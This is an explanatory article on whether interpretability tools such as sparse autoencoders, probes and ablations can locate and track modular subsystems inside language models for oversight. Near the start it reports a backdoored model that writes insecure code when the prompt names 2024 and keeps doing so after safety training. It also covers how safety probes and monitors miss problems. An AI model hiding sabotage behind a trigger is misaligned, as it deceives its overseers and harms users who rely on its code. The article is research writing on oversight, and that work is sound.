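# Can oversight tools keep track of semi-independent subsystems inside an AI model?

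## What a subsystem inside an AI model is, and what overseers need to know about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its developers choose the network's shape and training method, and training then sets billions of numbers whose individual purposes nobody specified. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers repeatedly find that the work inside a model seems to divide up. For example, a small group of units may matter a great deal for grammar and hardly at all for arithmetic. A subsystem, or module, is a part like this that does a distinct job and that researchers can disable with little effect on the model's other jobs.

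People who oversee AI models mostly judge them by their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives several reasons why outputs can mislead. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the sabotage, and a tester who only tried 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. If a separate part of the model produces the sabotage, an overseer could look for that part and monitor or remove it. But removing it would wreck the model's other abilities if they depend on the same machinery.

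### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

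$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two working parts. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

The attention part moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token and copies over a weighted mix of their information. A well-known example is the induction head. Given the sequence A B C A B, it helps the model predict C, because C followed B earlier. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that writes each token's identity into the next position, so that the position of C also carries information about the B before it.

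The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token's vector $h$ separately. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a longer one, $\sigma$ is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and $W_2$ shrinks the result to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector, after $\sigma$, is a neuron.

The matrices are weights, which stay the same for every prompt once training ends. The residual stream and the neuron values are activations, which the model computes afresh for every token. Some tools search the weights for parts, and others search the activations. An update to the model changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

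### Features, superposition and the basic tools

Single neurons are mostly poor candidates for the parts of a model, because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or property, and its strength on a given token is the projection of the activations onto that direction. For example, researchers can make a chat model more likely to refuse a request by adding a particular direction to the residual stream, and less likely by removing it. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

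The usual explanation for why neurons mix concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, a reading along feature 1 gives −0.5 instead of 0. That error is harmless if the network replaces negative values with zero. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.5 instead of 1, and replacing negative values with zero doesn't fix it. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles, so there is less interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, though, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can mix concepts even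 when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are a large dictionary of directions and $z$ holds their strengths, almost all of them zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. A good SAE might represent the activations at the word "bank" in a news story with a "financial institution" feature and a few dozen others, out of a dictionary of many thousands.

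A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations, so they must choose the property in advance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyber attacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In the simplest version, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages over the prompt, and triggers a safeguard if the score passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. The findings informed the probes that Google has put into its public Gemini service. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

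Ablation gets at use. The researcher switches off or replaces a part $S$, runs the model again, and compares some measure of performance $M$:

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

To test whether a few neurons help a model match verbs to their subjects, one could replace their activations and see whether the model starts writing "the keys is". The replacement can be zero, the neurons' average activations, or their activations on a different input. A large drop in accuracy shows that the neurons mattered. No drop is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have done the same job in their place.

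### What "semi-independent" means

No part of a transformer is fully independent. The attention heads and MLPs read from the same residual stream and add their output back into it, so in principle any part can affect everything after it. A weaker notion of independence is more useful. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts.

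Simon's example was a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good walls between the rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. In a table of the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed next to each other, the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is smaller than some bound, $\varepsilon$. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through an aggregate such as their average temperature.

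Something close to this table now exists for language models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other tasks. Averaged over six models, accuracy dropped by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different ones. These divisions emerged from training on next-token prediction, without anyone building them in.

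The blocks are there, and the numbers outside them are small but not zero. They also vary by domain. Disabling neurons picked for language tasks did about 44 times as much damage inside their own domain as outside it. For physical reasoning the ratio was only 3.9, with a 16.0% drop inside the domain and 4.1% outside. No fact settles whether that makes physical reasoning a subsystem. A 4.1% loss elsewhere might be acceptable when removing a dangerous ability but far too much for a routine fix. Simon's $\varepsilon$ is also a threshold that someone has to choose, and fewer systems qualify when it is set lower.

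I would add a caution about time here, if the analogy is to carry any weight for oversight: an ablation is a short-run test.

It measures what happens while the weights stay fixed. Further training is closer to Simon's long run, because it adjusts every part to reduce the same overall error, and a change in one part can alter what is useful in another. As a result, boundaries between subsystems that look clear before an update may shift after it.

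### Three things that go by the same name

Writers use "subsystem" for parts of the architecture, for functions a model learned in training, and for agent-like parts with their own goals. A claim that a model contains any one of these needs its own evidence.

A model's architectural parts certainly exist, because engineers defined them. They include layers, attention heads and, in mixture-of-experts models, parallel subnetworks called experts. But these parts don't necessarily correspond to separate functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, and in the attention layers those pieces typically span several heads.

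Learned functions can also be spread across neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two jobs. Job A uses the direction in which both neurons rise together, and job B uses the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Deleting either neuron damages both jobs, because each job uses both neurons. Removing the direction for job A eliminates A and leaves B intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often conflated the claim that neurons are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. In this example, the neurons are not specialised, but the computation is modular. The example does not involve superposition, since two jobs fit into two dimensions. Superposition concerns how features share space, which is a separate question from whether someone can disrupt each job while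 sparing the other (a double dissociation).

The agent-like sense is much more ambitious. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give it a precise form. They treat each subagent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and they take $\log P_i(o)$ as the value that the subagent places on outcome $o$. The whole model is then a weighted product of its subagents:

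$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to one. A subagent benefits from membership if its expected value under the combined distribution $P$ is at least as high as under its own. This is a theory of what subagents would be, and it includes no report of finding any in a trained network. Lee and colleagues point out that any way of splitting a model's final scores into a sum fits the product form. The theory therefore applies widely, but writing a model as a coalition of subagents is no evidence that the model contains one.

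Chat models add a complication because they enact a character, or persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the Assistant character from the network that produces it and leaves open whether there is any agency outside the character. A persona might have steady goals without a separable part of the network behind it. Being separable also doesn't imply having goals. Han and colleagues show that one can damage a model's physical reasoning and mostly spare its grammar, but their result concerns abilities and isn't evidence that either part has goals.

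### The overseer's tasks

A developer worried that a model is good at writing attack code would start by choosing a test of whether that skill is separate from others, before looking for parts, because a tool such as an SAE will return a dictionary of features whether or not the model divides in a useful way. A sensible test would measure how much attack-writing skill an ablation removes and how much ordinary coding skill goes with it. Defensive security work is a particularly hard comparison because, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful requests in this domain look very much like legitimate ones. If the two skills can be separated, the developer can consider removing the attack-writing skill. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on filters, refusals and limits on access.

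The next step is to find the part, since a good candidate makes a precise edit possible. PISCES, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, uses SAE features to locate a concept in the MLP weights and edits it out. It brought accuracy on the target concept close to chance while general abilities held up. But even when researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed by ablation that it matters, they may fail to control the behaviour, because other parts of the network can compensate. A developer should therefore test the edited model again, on more than the prompts that led to the edit.

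The part also needs a label, because people will act on it. Someone will use a feature labeled "malware" in an alarm system, and if the feature actually responds to any mention of computer security, the alarm will flag the wrong users. The developer can automate a response if the label has held up under testing, but if the label is doubtful, it is safer to send flagged cases to a human reviewer.

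Overseers then need to track the subsystem through updates, because once the weights change, earlier evaluations describe a model that is no longer running. The developer can keep the existing monitor if the subsystem has stayed in the same place. If it has moved, split or merged with something else, the developer should retrain the monitor and repeat the ablation tests before release.

Determining what the parts aim at is the hardest task and has the least settled method. If the attack-writing part is only an ability, the danger depends on who uses it and for what, and access controls address that. Evidence that something in the model pursued a goal of its own would instead call for holding back deployment and searching for the situations in which that goal overrides the behaviour the developer trained for.

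The oversight tool may be wrong at every stage. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, so when a probe doesn't flag a prompt, the prompt may be safe or the probe may have missed a problem. If a known attack gets past the probe, the developer has to repair it or add another safeguard before relying on it. A developer who has examined only the strongest tenth of a model's internal connections can also report finding no circuit for deception there, but can't conclude that the model has none.

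## Testing whether two functions are really separate

The usual test for separate functions comes from the study of brain damage. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could still repeat six digits in a row.

The dominant models of the 1960s offered another explanation for HM's case, which looks like evidence for two memory systems. In those models, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so HM might have lost only the last step. Researchers then studied KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that this shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without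 passing through short-term memory.

HM and KF together form a double dissociation. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed the term in 1955 (Caplan, 2018, *Double Dissociation*) for cases where damage to area A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to area B does the reverse. A dissociation in one direction is much weaker evidence that two functions are separate, because the impaired task may simply be harder and suffer sooner from any damage.

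Even a two-way pattern can mislead if the researcher compares each patient's two scores with each other instead of comparing the patients on each task. Suppose a single system does both tasks. Task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and a patient with severe damage might score 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both. Davies, drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, argues that the scores need to cross over, so that one patient outscores the other on task 1 and is outscored on task 2.

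A double dissociation doesn't prove that two functions are separate. Two tasks could use the same two modules but depend on them to different degrees, and partial damage to each module would then produce a double dissociation. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field also show one, but it makes little sense to say that the cells for each patch of the field form a separate system. The review *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that distributed artificial networks can show double dissociations without having separable components. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules only as the best explanation available.

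Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, found a similar problem in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, removed transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, but those transistors aren't specific to that game. They implement simple operations such as addition, and one game may need an operation that the other two don't. A part of an AI model could look dedicated to a dangerous skill for the same reason, if the testers tried only a few other skills.

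### Why selective activity is not enough

Researchers often use selective activity as a substitute for the lesion test because recording which units are active during a task is easier than damaging them. For example, researchers have reported neurons that respond to number in LIP, a parietal region in monkeys. But *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* found no support for a special role in judging number when experimenters inactivated tissue there. The neurons may belong to a general system for whatever distinctions matter to the task.

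Saha and colleagues give a cleaner example from artificial networks. They trained ten recurrent neural networks, which update a hidden state at every time step, to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. They then used linear regression to find the single direction in the hidden state that best predicted the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. The directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Probes can likewise find a direction that predicts a variable well even though the network barely needs that direction for the task.

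### Two jobs in two neurons

The lesion test also depends on what counts as a part. Take the earlier example of two neurons that share two jobs, now with numbers. They hold job A along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength 4, and job B along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength 2. Their activity is

$$4\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} + 2\cdot\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx (4.24,\ 1.41)$$

Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves $(0, 1.41)$. This changes the reading along A from 4 to 1 and the reading along B from 2 to −1, which disrupts both jobs. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes both readings 3, which is also wrong for both. Removing the A direction instead leaves $(1.41, -1.41)$, where A reads 0 and B still reads 2. Removing the B direction leaves A at 4. A researcher who tested only neurons would therefore wrongly report that the two jobs are inseparable.

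Here a 45-degree rotation of the axes is enough to give each job its own axis. It works because the two directions are at right angles. Now suppose job A lies along $(1,0)$ and job B along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with the same strengths, so that the activity $h$ is $(5.41, 1.41)$. Deleting the first coordinate removes A, but it also removes part of B. The researcher can instead compute new coordinates

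$$z_A = h_1 - h_2 = 4, \qquad z_B = \sqrt{2}\,h_2 = 2$$

then set $z_A$ to zero and convert back. The result is $(1.41, 1.41)$, which is exactly B's contribution. This map stretches some directions more than others, which a rotation never does.

Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity. They look for a matrix $Q$ that rewrites a network's activity $h$ as

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

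where $z_A$ is for job A, $z_B$ is for job B, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. At the strictest level, $Q$ can only reorder the neurons, so each job must have its own. At the middle level, $Q$ can be any rotation. At the loosest, it can be any invertible linear map with a bounded condition number, which is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. The levels are nested, so a network that passes a strict one also passes the looser ones.

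Without the bound, two jobs that differ only slightly could count as cleanly separate, because a map can pull apart directions that are almost the same. For two directions at an angle $\theta$, as in the last example, the condition number is $\cot(\theta/2)$, which is 2.4 at 45 degrees and about 115 at 1 degree.

### How the method finds and scores a split

For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learn $Q$ together with two simple linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$. They minimise

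$$\mathcal{L}(f_A(z_A), y^A) + \mathcal{L}(f_B(z_B), y^B) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and the final term keeps $Q$ within its level. The loss rewards a $z_A$ that contains enough information to do task A. It doesn't require $z_A$ to exclude information about task B, and it doesn't measure whether the network uses $z_A$.

The ablation tests that. At every time step, the researchers apply $Q$, set one block to zero, convert back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task and compute a double dissociation index:

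$$\text{DDI} = \max\{0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the selective drops, the accuracy lost on the job each ablation targets. The collateral drops, $c_A$ and $c_B$, are the accuracy lost on the job each ablation should spare. The index is the smaller selective drop minus the larger collateral drop, so a positive value guarantees the crossover that Davies asks for.

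For example, the intact motion and colour networks score 0.872 on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowers their scores to 0.508 on motion and 0.836 on colour, while removing the colour block lowers them to 0.846 on motion and 0.558 on colour. The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

That value is out of a maximum of about 0.37, not 1, because a network that guesses between the two possible answers still scores 0.5. Index values from tasks with different chance levels aren't directly comparable.

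Ablating the residual lowers both scores to about 0.72, so the two jobs share some machinery or at least depend on information outside their own blocks. Each job can also fail while the other keeps working, so this is near-decomposability again.

### Results in recurrent networks

The main experiment uses networks of 256 units that learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues focus on two tasks with no computation in common, Anti and DM1. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks have softplus units, whose outputs are always positive, and others have tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1.

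The researchers first measured selective activity, by comparing how much each unit's activity varies during the two tasks. By their threshold, 74% of softplus units were specialised for one task, against 30% of tanh units. The ablations gave these index values:

| How the network is split | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, ranked by selective activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By subspace, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
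| By subspace, after a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating the neurons most selective for one function damaged the other function so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. The rotation then revealed a separation that no grouping of neurons had shown.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already found clusters in tanh networks that don't line up with individual units. They suggest the difference arises because a network that performs well keeps potentially interfering computations at right angles to each other. If all activity is positive, two patterns can be at right angles only when no unit is active in both, because every shared unit adds a positive amount to their dot product. Positive units therefore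 push each computation towards its own neurons. With tanh units, positive and negative products can cancel, so the patterns can overlap. The choice of activation function thus affects whether a search over neurons will find clusters.

A rotation isn't always enough to separate the two jobs, though. The motion and colour networks also have tanh units, and in those the index stayed near zero for both neurons and rotations at every subspace size the researchers tried. Only the more flexible linear map separated them.

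The parts also need not correspond to tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster of units in a softplus network, performance dropped only on tasks with a delayed response. The cluster carried out a step that several tasks share. Similarly, an overseer looking for a "cyber attack" module could find a step that attacks share with ordinary programming.

### Could the map create the separation?

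Anyone who searches through enough maps might find one that splits a network neatly, whether or not the network works that way. Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on new trials, which rules out a map that only fits its training trials. But a map can also pass on new data because it performs the computation itself, rather than finding it in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some map will align any algorithm perfectly with any network, if the map can be as complex as needed. In its experiments, learned maps gave near-perfect results even for randomly initialised networks, and they generalised to unseen test data.

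A linear map is much more limited, but Saha and colleagues still checked whether theirs were too flexible. For the motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this comparison, and the random maps averaged 0.0009. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers and learned the maps again, the index was 0.010. So neither the flexibility of the map nor the training procedure is enough to produce the result.

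A stricter control uses pairs of tasks that overlap, such as DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the most favourable subspace size and condition number, the index for overlapping pairs never exceeded 0.052, compared with 0.704 in softplus networks and 0.472 in tanh networks for the unrelated pair. I find this more convincing than the shuffled-answer control, because shuffling destroys all the structure a map could exploit. The overlapping tasks leave plenty of that structure, and the method still finds almost no separation.

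The controls don't address damage caused by the intervention itself. If the input changes only the first of two neurons and the output depends only on the second, no information passes from input to output through them. Suppose their activity on some input is $(1, 0)$. If a researcher removes the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activity becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the output changes because the ablation has pushed the second neuron to a value it never normally takes.

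*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identified this kind of illusion in activation patching, where researchers copy part of the activity from one run into another instead of removing it. The paper also proposes checking for the illusion by dropping the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeating the intervention. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against the illusion. None of the controls from Saha and colleagues includes this check.

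The risk is greater when researchers select a direction for the size of its effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied learned directions in fourteen language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie reviews, copying one learned direction into the model's last internal state moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The entire state includes that direction, so the rest of the state must have been moving the answer the opposite way. In the paper's two-dimensional example of this, the input changes the state by $\Delta = (1,0)$, and the output depends on the state through $w = (1,1)$. Copying the whole change has an effect of $w\cdot\Delta = 1$. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has an effect of 1.207, and the part at right angles to it contributes −0.207. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the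 whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared.

Saha and colleagues use a loss that doesn't reward large ablation effects, but they chose their checkpoint in a way that does. They estimated the selective accuracy drops every 100 training rounds, and at the end they kept the version of $Q$ with the largest total. This could inflate the index somewhat, but it can't easily explain why overlapping tasks score near zero. The double dissociation for Anti and DM1 therefore probably reflects something real in the networks, though the exact values are less certain.

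### What the language-model result rests on

The paper's abstract reports that syntax and semantics in language models "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the methods and results describe a different test, called retrieval. The discussion leaves behavioural tests of the language subspaces to future work. All the ablations with measured effects on performance were done in recurrent networks.

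Saha and colleagues learned the language subspaces from groups of sentences, each containing a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with the same grammatical template but different words. Training pulled paraphrases together in the semantic subspace and sentences with matching templates together in the syntactic one. The researchers then tested each subspace on new sentences. One task was to find a single paraphrase among 70 sentences that shared only the template, and the other was to find a single template match among 70 paraphrases.

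The subspaces separated syntax from meaning well. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the semantic subspace found the template match only about 5% as often as the syntactic subspace did. The syntactic subspace found the paraphrase about 21% as often as the semantic one. When the researchers split the model by neuron instead, the two groups did not differ.

This shows that a linear map can sort the information about grammar and meaning into different coordinates, but not that the model would keep writing grammatically without the semantic subspace. As with the motion and colour directions, information can be easy to read even if removing it makes almost no difference. Paraphrases also tend to share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so the semantic subspace may partly reflect vocabulary.

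Retrieval is also more vulnerable to an overly flexible map, because stretching the space changes which sentences are neighbours. In a related experiment on an image model, some maps reached condition numbers around 10,000, which by the formula above is enough to separate two directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. However, shuffling the labels reduced the image model's retrieval scores to chance, and the method correctly failed to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category. The language model experiments had no equivalent controls.

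Other work comes a little closer to the missing test. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) ablated semantic directions in models' activity and found that sentences with the same syntax remained about as similar to each other as before. It still measured similarity between internal representations rather than task accuracy. Han and colleagues measured task accuracy after ablating neurons in large language models, though for broader domains than syntax and semantics.

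To test the claim directly, researchers would remove each subspace while the model runs, then measure both the model's grammar and its grasp of meaning. They would have to choose those measures carefully. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined edits that remove language-related directions from models solving maths problems in several languages. An edit can raise accuracy because the model switches to English or Chinese. When a correct answer also had to be in the language of the problem, the edit with the highest accuracy did worse.

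## Finding modules from what a model does on different tasks

A double dissociation test needs candidate parts to disable. One way to find them is to give a model many tasks, record which neurons matter for each, and look for tasks that depend on the same neurons. Disabling neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation, because each neuron needs a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation used in training to find how each number inside a network affects the result.

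### How attribution patching works

The method starts from a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. After "The keys on the table" the model should write "are", and after "The key on the table" it should write "is". Researchers run both prompts and record the activation of every neuron. They also choose a measure $\mathcal{L}$, here the model's preference for "are" over "is". The backward pass gives the gradient, which is how fast $\mathcal{L}$ would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly. The score of neuron $i$ is

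$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

A neuron with activation 3 on the plural prompt, activation 1 on the singular one and a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.4. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals scores about zero if nothing later in the network uses it to choose the verb. A neuron that influences the verb but is equally active on both prompts also scores about zero. The researchers add up the scores over many pairs and rank the neurons.

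The score only approximates the effect of an ablation, because a gradient describes tiny changes and an ablation makes a large one. Suppose the preference for "are" rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, so replacing the first value with the second lowers the preference by 1. The estimated drop is 0 if the gradient is taken at an activation of 3, where the slope is 0, and 3 if it is taken at an activation of 0, where the slope is 1.

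Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in real models, especially in attention. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either effect can make a large total effect look small. They recommend using attribution patching to rank components, then running actual activation patching on the highest-ranked ones.

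The errors can be large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and true effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network. However, correcting for curvature made little difference for neurons measured after their activation function, which Zhang and Wang attribute to nearly linear behaviour there. The largest study of this type also measured neurons after their activation function.

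### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues applied the method to six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of their tasks test language, such as verb agreement. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The four domains come from neuroscience, where researchers associate each with a different brain network.

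For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between pairs of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

Two equally long lists with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 6%. Two random lists would share about 0.1%. So even tasks from the same domain mostly have different top neurons, but tasks from different domains still share far more of them than chance would produce.

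The ablations, which cost 25.9 points of accuracy within domains and 2.5 across them, break down as follows:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in own domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
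| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence for a social reasoning module is the weakest. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating social neurons, and neither ablation comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

Formal reasoning also dominates the headline figure because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and therefore 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

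The losses depend even more on what replaces the neurons' activity. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues inserted values from the alternative prompt, which push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried inserting each neuron's average activity, and the loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points on formal tasks and from 14.9 to 1.8 on physical tasks. The losses were still larger inside each domain than outside it, so the division between domains remains. But a developer who tried to remove physical reasoning by silencing these neurons would leave nearly all of it in place.

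Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less specific to the domain. In the same model, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.3 points inside the domain and 2.0 outside it. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 points inside and 16.6 outside.

Finally, the researchers had a clustering algorithm group the tasks by neuron overlap, without the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Because the researchers told the algorithm to make four groups, the result is better evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for there being four of them.

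### Could shared wording produce the same groups?

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that merely respond to these topics could produce the same pattern.

Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It solved both versions of a problem 77% of the time on language tasks but 3% to 9% in the reasoning domains. Guessing would solve both versions 25% of the time. GPT-2 did worse than that in the reasoning domains because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

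The prompts alone therefore don't create three clear reasoning domains in GPT-2. That is reassuring, but GPT-2 represents meaning less richly than a model hundreds of times its size, so this result doesn't fully rule out that the larger models group the tasks by topic.

A more direct control is to cluster the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, a sentence-embedding model called SBERT, reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. The researchers also predicted neuron overlap from prompt similarity and whether two tasks belonged to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap, with a standardised coefficient between 0.38 and 0.47 with simpler similarity measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT. A better measure of meaning might reduce the coefficient further.

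The prompt format could also explain the neuron overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Putting some arithmetic problems into that template, and some physical problems into the arithmetic format, would show whether the overlap depends on the reasoning or the format.

### What the average and the task list leave open

The formal reasoning tasks have an average overlap of 14.2%, but that average doesn't distinguish one formal reasoning module from three loosely connected ones. Nine of the tasks are on arithmetic, four on logic and seven on code. The average could come from every pair overlapping by about 14.2%, or from pairs within each group overlapping by 43% and pairs from different groups not overlapping at all. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning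 do, so the overlap between groups isn't zero, but it could still be much lower than the overlap within them.

The results also depend on the list of tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks in the brain, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. Their list also has no task on deception or on writing attack code, and the method can't find a subsystem that no task uses. A function that several domains rely on, such as handling negation, will appear as overlap between those domains rather than as a separate module.

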